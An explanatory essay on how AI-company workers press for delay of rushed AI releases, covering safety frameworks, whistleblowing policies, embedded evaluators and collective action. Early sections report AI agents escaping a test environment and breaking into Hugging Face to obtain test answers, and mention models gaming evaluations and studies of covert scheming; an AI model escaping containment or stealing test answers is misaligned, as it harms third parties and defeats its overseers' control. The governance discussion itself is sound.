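# How workers in AI and technology companies raise concerns about rushed AI releases and press for delay

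## How an AI release is decided and where a worker can ask for delay

An AI release happens when a company makes an AI system available to people outside it. Before that, researchers train the system, staff start using it for work (internal deployment), testers look for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, engineers add safeguards, and someone with authority approves the release. A worker who thinks the company is moving too fast can object at any of these stages, but the person to persuade, the evidence available and what would be lost by waiting change from one stage to the next.

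Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, mostly make release decisions under a safety framework. This is a set of rules that the company writes, publishes and can change, setting out which tests and safeguards a model needs before training or release goes ahead. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* described the idea early. Under this approach, a company sets risk thresholds in advance, commits to particular protections at each one, and is prepared to pause if those protections are missing. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later compared the companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The policies differ a good deal, but their shared features include conditions for halting development, a timetable for tests and some form of oversight.

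Much of the argument in late 2026 goes back to July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skill escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get the test answers. Hugging Face contained the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). OpenAI (2026) published its own account on 21 July. The company had missed or failed to act on several earlier warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The research groups METR and Redwood Research published a separate analysis in August, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026). California later sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general called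 the incident one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

### One model, from training to release

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is a useful example because OpenAI wrote about most of the stages as they happened. Astra had no part in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI now divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one to the next, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

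During training, researchers see test scores and warnings from automated monitors, which check the model's reasoning and actions for things like unauthorised access. The most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Staff on call can therefore stop work at this stage without waiting for the chief executive. Stopping a whole run is more disruptive. After the July incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned run until 28 August. It wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that the new monitoring adds roughly 20% to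 the computing power used by the monitored work.

Internal deployment gets less attention from outside, since there is no launch and usually no announced date, and few people outside the company would know enough to object. It still carries risk, because staff give the model real tools and access. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the top risk level for cybersecurity, and it paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Delaying internal deployment leaves colleagues without a tool that may speed up their own research.

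Test results determine which rules apply to a model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds. A model is "High" if it significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It is "Critical" if it presents a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. Testers run automated evaluations and send a report to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders. The group can ask for deeper work, such as expert attacks on the system or laboratory studies. Experts watched Astra find unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system, and OpenAI rated it Critical in *Path to Astra* (2026).

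Testers cannot put a model in every situation it will meet, so they rely on proxies, and a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models prone to "metagaming", roughly guessing what a test is meant to measure, respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what one might expect. Models that did better in the test still tended to do better in use. The results are therefore informative, but two competent people can read them and disagree about a launch.

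Disagreements about safeguards are often about how much protection is enough. OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm but sets no percentage. Astra refused 91.5% of the forbidden cybersecurity requests in OpenAI's set of attempts to trick it, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Other layers of protection have to catch the remaining 8.5%. More weeks of work might close part of that gap. Stricter safeguards also inconvenience users, and OpenAI warned that Astra's would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security work.

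At the launch review, the Safety Advisory Group reads the reports on capabilities and safeguards. It can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or propose other conditions, but it cannot block a release. Under the 2025 framework, the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision, accepts any remaining risk, and can act without the group. The same leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. Ordinary employees have no vote, but they may request a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive material, and they may report a suspected breach of the framework. By this point, a delay means losing revenue and perhaps a lead over rivals, and many people have planned around the date.

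The last step can be a staged release, in which a company opens the system to a small group and widens access as checks go well. OpenAI gave Astra's advanced cybersecurity features to a few testers first and kept them out of the general version. In November it released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding security flaws, to selected customers, with wider access to follow over some weeks. Waiting can also reduce safety, because most defenders lack the tool while access is restricted. OpenAI said that its researchers had used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 serious and previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

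Since November 2026, outsiders have also had some view of these stages. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations whose staff work inside the company as independent assessors, called embedded evaluators. They may see source code, training data and monitoring systems, among other things, according to ITPro. The arrangement is of limited help to a worker with a concern. One of the four organisations, Apollo Research, must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

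### Companies that build on someone else's model

Most companies that ship AI use a supplier's model rather than training a frontier model themselves. For example, a bank might add a chatbot to its app, or a software firm might add a coding agent. The head of the product usually decides on the release, after whatever security, privacy and legal checks the company already runs. The company may have no safety framework, in which case a worker who objects has to appeal to a privacy policy, a contract, industry rules, or common sense.

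Staff there also have less information. They have only the supplier's system card (the safety document published with a model) and the results of their own trials. The supplier may have tested whether the model deletes files or exposes private data, but in its own environments, which differ from the bank's systems. The supplier can also change how the product behaves. If OpenAI's monitor flags a task that Astra is doing through another company's software, the task stops, and that company's engineers need to know what happens to a half-finished payment or database change. But delay often does little harm, because the app already works without the chatbot, and a manager can leave the feature switched off for most customers while a few try it.

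### What a worker can ask for

People use "delay" to mean several different requests, the simplest of which is a later release date. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that Astra came out some weeks late, and the company said it had used the time to strengthen protections. A later date does little by itself, because the system will have the same faults unless someone uses the extra time to fix them.

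A narrower release keeps the launch date but limits the number of users or the features they get. Managers can agree to this more easily than to a delay, which is one reason for objectors to consider it. It works poorly when a few users could cause the harm, or when the company plans to publish the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), because the company cannot take them back once they are published.

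More tests make sense when a particular result could change the release decision. A launch review can act on a worker's request for more tests if the worker names the test and the score that would settle the decision. Workers can separately ask the company to disclose results, which need not delay the release. This may mean showing colleagues the full findings, telling the board, or publishing them.

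Pausing a training run is the most expensive delay a worker can request, and the earliest. It suits dangers that arise before any release, such as the July incident, which delaying the launch of a finished product would not have addressed.

Finally, a worker can ask for a rule change, which may come too late for the current launch but would still apply to every later one. For example, under its 2025 framework, OpenAI had to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified the standard that its safeguards must meet. The company expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 18 August 2026, when Astra had possibly reached it, OpenAI was still promising the update while smaller-scale training continued. OpenAI said stricter controls covered that training. An employee could reasonably have asked whether those controls amounted to the standard OpenAI was required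 to specify.

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to cover its duties under Californian and European law (OpenAI, 2026). The older framework goes further in places, so a launch could break the company's own rules and still be lawful.

### Where deadlines come from

Some of the pressure comes from competitors. Experts told Nolan that no company can credibly slow down alone, because less cautious rivals would gain ground. Under its safety rules, OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. The change must not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and OpenAI must acknowledge it publicly and remain more protective than the rival.

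Investors also influence release decisions, because a company about to sell shares has reason to show new products on time. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were taking different public positions on whether to pause while both prepared for expected stock market listings.

Once a company announces a release date, any delay is public and customers complain. Testing comes late in the process, so if training overruns and the date doesn't move, testers lose that time. A company can avoid some of this by not announcing a date. On 1 September OpenAI said the broad version of Astra was coming soon and declined to be more specific, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Governments can also force a delay, as US officials did in the summer of 2026 with the full rollout of OpenAI's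 GPT-5.6.

### Who has to prove what

When the evidence is unclear, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. The launch goes ahead if staff must show that it is unsafe, but waits if managers must show that it is safe. Engineers who opposed the 1986 launch of the space shuttle Challenger complained that they had to prove it was unsafe.

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the burden of proof depends on a model's automated test scores. If the scores stay below the warning level, the Safety Advisory Group may recommend doing nothing further, and anyone still worried has to make the case for further action. Above that level, the group must be confident in the safeguards before it recommends release. A dispute over whether a model has crossed the warning level is therefore also about who has to prove what. The 30-minute rule for training alerts puts the burden on those who want to continue.

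A safety case places that burden on the company from the start. It is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Aviation and nuclear power already rely on safety cases. In September 2026, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an aspiration, since each new level of ability brings behaviour that nobody has studied. A safety case would make it easier for a worker to object, because they could point to a weak step in a written argument instead of challenging a general feeling that things are fine.

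### Voice, exit and four views of what to do

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, supplies the standard terms for the choice a worried employee faces. When an organisation gets worse, its members can try to change it (voice) or leave (exit). A believable threat to leave can make managers listen, but if leaving is easy, the people who care most may go first, and the organisation loses its best critics. Loyalty, in Hirschman's account, keeps people in place long enough for voice to have a chance of working. His account fits AI companies imperfectly, because he was writing about organisations in decline and a company that rushes a release may be doing very well by most measures.

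People disagree about whether and how a worker should press for delay. Some think the worker should use the company's own channels, because the people there have the facts and can still change the launch. Others think a lone objector is easy to ignore, so colleagues should act together through petitions, refusals or a union. Some believe a company under this much pressure will not correct itself, and that the worker should go to regulators or the public, or resign. Others would usually keep to the schedule, because they think delay also harms people and a rival may release first.

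## The case for using the company's own channels

The practical argument for raising a concern inside the company first is that the evidence about an unreleased model is there, and so are the people who can change the release date. An engineer who doubts a test result can open the logs, rerun the test and talk to the colleague who designed it. She may learn that another team has already fixed the fault, or that it is worse than she thought. A journalist or regulator with the same worry would first have to ask the company for the facts. OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy (2026) similarly asks staff to discuss safety concerns in ordinary meetings first because judging them can be "a high context endeavor".

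A worker who raises a concern internally also breaks no confidence. OpenAI lists leaks to the media as misconduct, alongside theft and bribery, and Google tells staff in its code of conduct to keep confidential material within the company. Keeping the concern internal avoids alerting attackers to a flaw that nobody has fixed yet. The worker can still go to a regulator or resign if the company ignores her, but it is much harder to go back to a quiet conversation with the launch manager after a newspaper has printed the story.

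Most people who take a concern outside their company seem to have raised it internally first. According to the US financial regulator's 2021 report, three-quarters of the people who received awards from its whistleblower programme had first raised the matter at work. *AI Companies*, an open call to company leaders from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, cites this figure and a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed US firms. Firms with more internal reports had fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. That is encouraging, but well-run firms may simply attract more reports and also get into less trouble. Evidence about fines and lawsuits also may not apply to a dispute over a safety test.

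However, about 95% of the retaliation cases that the regulator documented involved people who had first reported internally, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). This is weaker evidence against internal reporting than it seems, because if most people report internally first, most of those who face retaliation will have done so too. Still, nobody should assume that reporting internally is the safe option.

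### From the manager to the board

A worker's manager is usually the first and quickest person to tell. The manager knows the schedule and can often arrange another test or a smaller launch without anyone else's approval. OpenAI requires its managers to take concerns seriously and pass them on promptly. But the manager may have promised the launch date to someone else. A short written note after the conversation helps, because the concern then does not depend on the manager's memory.

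The launch review comes next, because the reviewers are already deciding whether the system is ready. A concern raised there can become a condition of release. Workers have to submit it before the meeting in a form the reviewers can use, generally by pointing to a test result or a missing safeguard. OpenAI's examples of safety concerns include gaps in testing or launch processes and insufficient protection against known misuse.

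If the reviewers are unconvinced, the safety team may be able to reproduce the problem. Its members have tools and access that a product engineer lacks, and their findings are harder to dismiss as one person's opinion. At a company that builds on another firm's model, the security or privacy team may have to do this instead. The safety team can advise against a launch, but at OpenAI the chief executive decides.

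An anonymous hotline is for workers who do not want their manager to know they complained. OpenAI opened one, the Integrity Line, in April 2024. Its compliance team can reply to a reporter through the line without learning who they are. Alphabet, Google's parent company, warns people who report anonymously that it cannot contact them, so they must check back in case the investigators have questions. Checking back matters for AI concerns because an investigator will probably need to ask which version of the model failed and how. Anonymity also offers little protection when only a few people have seen the result in question.

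Another limitation of hotlines is that when the legal department handles the reports, its lawyers work for the company and have no duty to the reporter. The National Whistleblower Center, a US nonprofit, therefore generally advises insiders to avoid internal channels, especially those that company lawyers run, according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). AIWI recommends seeing an independent lawyer before escalating anything serious.

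A report that the company has broken its own safety framework is a stronger complaint, because the worker can point to a published rule. Anthropic has an anonymous channel for such reports, along with an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services and a general forum for suggesting safety improvements. At OpenAI, the wording of a report affects how the company handles it. OpenAI lists failure to comply with its framework as an example of a safety concern, which leads to an informal review. It treats an intentional violation of its AI safety policies as misconduct, which can lead to an investigation with target dates, so a worker with evidence that someone skipped a required test on purpose has reason to say so plainly.

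The last internal step is a committee of the board, which few workers can reach directly. OpenAI's compliance team decides whether to take a safety concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. Google lets staff report misconduct by the chief executive or other top executives to the audit committee of Alphabet's board, but they have to do so by post.

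### What the four companies promise

The published rules vary in detail and scope. OpenAI has a full policy, dated 12 January 2026. Anthropic published a policy in December 2025 that covers only breaches of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Google DeepMind's staff come under Google's code of conduct and internal policies that outsiders cannot read. Meta (2026) has a public code that refers to a separate Whistleblower and Complaint Policy.

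*Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) contains companies' own descriptions of themselves, given in answer to a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. Meta was the only one of five American companies that did not respond, according to Fortune (2025).

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Employees, interns, contractors and others providing services | Employees and board members; apparently research partners too | Employees, temporary staff, vendors, contractors and interns | Officers, employees and contingent workers |
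| On what | Misconduct and, separately, any good-faith AI safety concern | Suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy | Breaches of the code, company policies or law; survey answers add wider safety concerns | Suspected breaches of the law, the code or company policies |
| To whom | Manager, compliance, HR, legal or the Integrity Line; for safety concerns, normal channels first, then compliance or the Integrity Line | Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president if the report is about that officer | Manager, HR, ethics office or helpline; audit committee for top executives | Manager, legal, compliance, employee relations, internal audit or the SpeakUp line |
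| Answer due | Misconduct: acknowledgement within 2 business days (a target), update within 30 days. Safety concerns: no deadline | AIWI reports no deadline | Public code: no deadline. Survey answers: 7, 30 and 90 days | "Promptly", with no number of days |
| Appeal | None stated | AIWI reports none | None on the merits; escalation if the company misses a deadline, according to its survey answers | None stated |

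The difference in the second row matters most to someone who wants a launch delayed. Many dangerous launches break no rule, and a worker may be worried because the people who wrote the rules did not foresee a problem. OpenAI accepts reports about any good-faith concern that its technology could harm people. Under its code, Meta invites reports about suspected violations, though it also encourages questions and tells people they need not have all the details. Anthropic's published policy is narrower than either, and the company handles other wrongdoing under policies it had not published. Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute that its rules also cover credible safety concerns that break no specific policy, pressure to suppress concerns, and misleading claims about what its AI can do. Google gave the same answer, while OpenAI left misleading claims off its list.

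AIWI praised OpenAI for promising an acknowledgement within two business days and an update within 30, but those promises are in the part of the policy about misconduct. For a safety concern, OpenAI promises only to follow up and to tell the person when its review has ended, by which time the model could be out. The policy does not mention the monthly updates to the worker that California's law on frontier AI requires. Google claims the most generous timetable. It said in the survey that it acknowledges a report within seven days, gives an update within 30 and an outcome within 90, and that a worker may go higher in the company or to outsiders if it misses those dates. None of this appears in the part of Google's public code on raising concerns, so nobody outside can check it. Waiting 90 days for an outcome also wouldn't help a worker worried about a launch the following week.

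OpenAI is open about the limits of its appeals process. When it reviews a safety concern, it considers whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, not whether their decision is correct. The company tells staff that if a decision had good intentions, sound reasoning and real debate behind it, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". That is reasonable, since no company could reopen every launch until everyone agreed. But it means the process offers little to a worker who thinks the decision-makers saw the results and reached the wrong conclusion. Workers have a much better chance if their concern is that the decision-makers haven't seen the results.

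All four companies forbid retaliation. AIWI objects that a worker may not be able to enforce a company policy's promise in court.

### The campaign to publish the policies

AIWI began a campaign called Publish Your Policies in July 2025. OpenAI was then the only frontier developer to have published its policy, according to Whistleblower-Netzwerk (2025), the German nonprofit that hosts AIWI. OpenAI had done so in October 2024, after a public row over agreements that stopped former staff from criticising it. More than 35 people and organisations signed AIWI's call, including lawyers, academics and former employees of AI companies.

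The campaign first asks companies to publish their whole policy, including who handles reports, how long the process takes and whether workers can appeal. AIWI calls this Level 1. Level 2 is evidence that the system works, such as the number of reports and retaliation complaints, and the share of workers who left the company after making a report. AIWI argues that publishing the policy does companies no commercial harm, because a reporting procedure contains no trade secrets, and that companies such as the chip-equipment maker ASML already publish theirs.

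AIWI also found in interviews that many current and former insiders did not know about their company's reporting system or did not understand it. One person in its survey wrote that it felt uncomfortable even to ask. This evidence is suggestive at best, because AIWI does not give the number of people it interviewed, and people who talk to a whistleblower charity are likely to be more worried than their colleagues.

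Companies have been slow to publish their whistleblowing policies. Anthropic published its partial policy in December 2025, and AIWI noted that it was the first to do so without pressure from a scandal or a regulator. Anthropic also promised to monitor how well the policy works, but AIWI had no details of the monitoring. In January 2026 AIWI still listed xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as companies that had not published, and a month earlier it had also listed the French developer Mistral. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) found no public policy at the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud either. Google told the institute that it has a public policy and pointed to its code of conduct, but the institute did not accept that the code was enough.

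It is hard to know how much of this the campaign caused. AIWI sent OpenAI a review of the company's old three-page policy, and the 13-page replacement wholly or partly met eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations, but OpenAI said it had already started the revision. At least one AI company, which AIWI has not named, disliked the attention and sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter.

Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* questioned whether OpenAI's policy was serious or mainly public relations. As AIWI admits, publishing a policy cannot settle that, because a company can publish excellent rules and still have managers who quietly punish people. No company on AIWI's scorecard had reached Level 2. Until one does, a worker choosing between a hotline and a conversation with a trusted director can rely only on the policy's wording and colleagues' experience.

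### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators could be another channel. They do not report to the launch manager, and a worker can talk to them without going to the press. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to bring in independent evaluators with the same access as employees, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. OpenAI signed its first four agreements on 16 November. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed them in his newsletter thezvi and concluded that they were welcome but fell well short of Altman's promise.

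Each agreement has a narrow subject. Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against the company's intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. It had proposed a broader survey that included internal incidents such as the Hugging Face attack. Transluce has six weeks to assess OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four has the job of checking whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments, which a worker with a complaint about a rushed launch would most want them to do.

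The evaluators are also limited in what they can do with a worker's information. Apollo may not publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from a report, but not just because a finding is unflattering. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

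These rules have a sensible purpose, since an employee may be mistaken and some details would help attackers. In practice, they mean an employee can help Apollo more by suggesting where to look than by reporting what she knows. Apollo can do little with her word alone that the safeguards failed, but if she suggests which training records to examine, and Apollo has access to them, it can find the failure itself and publish it. Apollo's list of approved employees would still apply to that conversation.

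She might also hesitate. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October for allegedly sharing information with an outside safety organisation, and the three wrote that colleagues were now "afraid to speak".

The arrangement may become more useful in early 2027, when OpenAI and Transluce intend to run a second assessment of about eight weeks. It would include information on how test results affect release decisions. For now, embedded evaluators are a good source of second opinions on certain technical questions, but they are poorly suited to handling a report that a manager is ignoring a failed test.

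### Two stronger designs from other industries

Workers in some dangerous industries have stop-work authority, which lets anyone on a site, whatever their rank, halt a job that they believe puts people in immediate danger. Under the US rules for offshore oil and gas, a worker who sees such a danger gives notice to stop, and those who receive the notice must comply immediately. The person in charge of the job makes sure that it stops in a safe and orderly way. Work resumes when the person with final authority on the facility decides that the danger is absent or has passed, and the operator must put that decision in writing. Operators must let workers use this authority without fear of reprisal.

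Under a stop-work rule, a worker can halt drilling without first having to win the argument. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for training alerts is similar in this way, but it applies to the teams on call and starts with an automated alarm. A real stop-work rule would let any engineer on a training run or internal deployment pause it based on what she had seen.

The power to stop work would suit a product launch less well than an oil rig. People on a rig can often see a gas leak, but a dispute about a release is usually about how likely some future misuse is, and thousands of employees could have an opinion on that. A company might reasonably give the power only to people who work on the system, and let each stop last a day or two unless a reviewer extends it.

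The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses nuclear power plants, has a procedure for slower and more technical disputes. Staff who disagree with an agency position can file a "differing professional opinion", though they are expected to try informal discussion first. In the opinion, the objector describes the position they dispute, their own view, and what could happen if the agency does not adopt that view. A senior manager appoints a small panel to examine the opinion, including one member from a list the objector proposes. The panel reports to the manager, who decides and gives the objector written reasons. The objector can appeal, in most cases to the agency's top executive. The agency publishes a summary of the outcome.

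None of the four AI companies publicly promises its staff a reviewer of their own choosing or an appeal on the merits. Adding both would not be hard. The nuclear procedure, however, can take months, and filing an opinion does not in itself suspend the decision. The commission is also a regulator with no product to sell, so its managers lose less by admitting a mistake. An AI company would need a faster version, perhaps a panel that answers within five working days while the release waits.

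The commission also has a quicker process. Staff who review a draft document can decline to agree to it and attach their reasons, so the person responsible for it sees the objection before signing. An AI company could adopt this process for launch reviews almost immediately.

### A one-page request for two weeks

Most workers have neither of these procedures and will have to write to someone. In the following invented memo, the company is about to launch an AI assistant, built on another firm's model, that can make payments for small businesses.

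> **To:** Head of Product, who approves the launch
> **Copy:** Head of Security; launch review group
> **Date:** Monday 1 March
> **Request:** Move the launch of the payments assistant from Tuesday 9 March to Tuesday 23 March
>
> The assistant does not yet meet our launch checklist, which requires it to ask the customer before it sends money in at least 99% of test cases.
>
> In last week's test it asked in 388 of 400 cases, or 97%. In nine of the 12 failures, the bank connection had timed out and the assistant sent the payment again without asking. The logs and a recording are in the launch folder. The test used dummy accounts with more timeouts than we expect in real use, so the true failure rate may be lower, but I do not know by how much.
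>
> We need three working days to fix the retry code, five to repeat the test with extra timeout cases, and two to review the results. If the assistant then fails in no more than four of the 400 original cases, and never pays twice after a timeout, I will support the launch.
>
> If the date cannot move, we could launch on 9 March with payments switched off. Customers would still get invoices and reminders.
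>
> Please let me know your decision by noon on Thursday 4 March. If you have not decided by then, I will raise it at the launch review on Friday.

In the memo, the writer asks the head of product to apply a rule the company already has, which is easier than persuading her to accept a new one. The writer also deals with the likely reply that 12 failures were bad luck. If the assistant met the 99% standard, a test of 400 cases would produce about four failures on average, and 12 or more would occur only about once in a thousand tests, assuming the cases are independent. The admission about dummy accounts does the writer little harm, because someone else would have raised it anyway.

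She has also made the request hard to ignore, because one named person has to answer it by a particular day. If that person doesn't, there is still time to use the launch review. The alternative of switching off payments would let the head of product keep her release date while removing the danger. At a company with OpenAI's policy, the memo would also help with a later report to the compliance team, because it shows what the decision-maker knew and when.

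An employee of a frontier developer could use the same form, but the criterion may be vaguer. If the rule requires only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk, she will have to propose a number and justify it.

### What this view assumes

The case for internal channels assumes that someone who can delay a launch will listen before it happens. A worker who finds a problem two months ahead can go to her manager, then the safety team, then the launch review. With three days left, she may have to write to all three at once, and a hotline with a 30-day target will not help her.

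AIWI suggests that insiders ask how likely it is that senior management is unaware of the problem, and whether the report fits the company's commercial interests. Internal channels work best when a serious result has not reached the people in charge. They work much less well when those people have seen the result and accepted the risk, because every route inside the company eventually leads back to them or to a board that can overrule them but is rarely required to.

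A former Google DeepMind employee who tried to stop the company's work with the Pentagon, and then quit, described that second situation in Transformer. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had wanted a seat at the table to help decide when safety issues arose. By the writer's account, he had one for every disputed contract, yet the classified deal still contained no binding concessions to the employees who had objected. The dispute was about a military contract rather than a rushed release, and the writer allows that Hassabis may have prevented something worse.

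## The case for organising with colleagues

People who favour organising start from the fact that a company can ignore or replace one worker fairly easily, but not a large group whose skills it needs. A manager who has seen a bad test result and accepted the risk has little reason to change her mind when the same engineer objects a second time. She can thank him, move him to another project or wait for him to leave. She can't do the same if 60 of the 80 people who train the model object together, because replacing them would delay the release by much longer than they are asking for.

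Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, made a version of this argument in December 2026. He wants staff to object loudly, and sometimes to quit and speak in public, while journalists and advocates object from outside. He thinks such pressure has achieved a lot with modest effort, because many people at the companies sincerely want to do the right thing. The companies are also "scared their staff are going to conclude that they're the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and hire people. He adds that events are moving too quickly to wait for legislation every time.

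One of Wiblin's examples is a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately. Under the draft, the US government could halt the training of a model only if the Commerce Secretary took a detailed case to a single federal court, and the order would lapse after 45 days. After heavy criticism online, Anthropic said it would rewrite the part that limits state laws, though Wiblin thinks the promised changes would not fix the main problem. He urged Anthropic's staff to keep up the pressure and thought the policy team would probably give way. The episode is decent evidence that criticism can partly change a company's position, but weaker evidence that pressure from staff can, because Wiblin does not separate what employees did from the wider outcry.

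His argument does not require anyone to leave. In Hirschman's terms, a petition from valued staff is voice with an implied threat of exit, and a company that struggles to hire will notice it. This may apply to Google DeepMind's London office, where staff are trying to form a union. Steinhorn (2026) reports in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that departures are a major worry for the office's human resources team and that it has had no layoffs in years. New recruits are also hard to train, because one model may replace another while they are still learning. Her sources were union supporters and a researcher who had resigned in protest, so they had a motive to rate employees' leverage highly.

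Union organisers go further than Wiblin, because they want a formal right to negotiate. In The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026), a DeepMind employee said that management had ignored two petitions with hundreds of signatures each, and that the communications team gave "non-answers" to questions at staff meetings. The employee said a union would let staff raise the same concerns in negotiations and consider direct action if management still ignored them. Sofia Liguori, the researcher who resigned, told Steinhorn that AI regulation cannot succeed unless workers have the power to speak, because they see the technology develop before anyone else.

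The DeepMind dispute and several of the campaigns below are about military contracts. Workers who want a launch delayed can use the same methods, but they usually have much less time.

### Why people who agree stay apart

Suppose 40 people on a team privately think a launch should be delayed. Each would sign a petition that already had ten names on it, but none would sign first. So nobody signs, and each concludes that the others are content with the launch date.

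The sociologist Mark Granovetter gave the standard account of this problem in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). He considers choices with two options, such as whether to join a riot or a strike, where what each person stands to gain or lose depends on how many others take part. A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before she expects to gain more than she loses by joining, and so joins. Someone with a threshold of 0 will act alone. Strikes fit the model well because being one of a few strikers is dangerous, particularly for people with insecure jobs. Granovetter would expect teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds than teachers with it.

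His main example is a crowd of 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts. That is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join, and the two of them are enough for the person with threshold 2. This continues until all 100 have joined.

Granovetter then changes one person, replacing the one whose threshold is 1 with someone whose threshold is 2. The first person still acts, but everyone else is now waiting for at least two others, so nobody joins. The two crowds are almost identical, but an observer would probably describe the first as angry and the second as calm.

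The general rule is short. Let *F*(*x*) be the share of the group whose threshold is *x* or lower, and let *r*(*t*) be the share that has joined by round *t*. In the next round, everyone whose threshold has been met takes part, so

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*)).

The process stops when *F*(*r*) = *r*, because nobody else's threshold has been met. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, restate the condition for everyone to join. At every level of participation *L*, from zero up to one short of the whole group, more than *L* people must have thresholds of *L* or less. Granovetter's second crowd fails at *L* = 1, where only one person has a threshold of 1 or less. Macy and Evtushenko also describe a group in which everybody has a threshold of 1. They all care a great deal and would follow a single colleague, but nobody will go first.

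A manager therefore cannot safely infer from a petition with one name that only one person is worried. For an organiser, the second signer may matter as much as the first. In Granovetter's second crowd, she could get all 100 people to join by persuading one of the two people with threshold 2 to join after one other person instead of two.

Real people are less rigid than this. Macy and Evtushenko modelled people who randomly act a little before their threshold or hesitate a little after it, and found that groups with a strong interest in acting got stuck less often. Under one of their settings, someone who is waiting for two people in a group of 100 and sees only one has about a 45% chance of joining in each round. They also note that Granovetter did not test his model on data. Workers may be worse off than his crowd in one respect, because they often see only what their own team is doing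 and might not know if fifty colleagues elsewhere in the company had signed.

The model also implies a weakness in petitions as evidence, since extra signatures don't always make the case stronger. If ten engineers examine a test separately and all conclude that the system is unsafe, their manager learns something about the system. If 90 more sign because they have seen the first ten names, she learns how many people are willing to sign, but perhaps nothing more about the test. A good petition about a release therefore lists which signatories have read the results.

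### Signatures that wait for a number

If workers are each waiting for others to sign first, an organiser can collect names in private and promise to publish none of them until the list reaches an agreed number, so that nobody has to go first in public.

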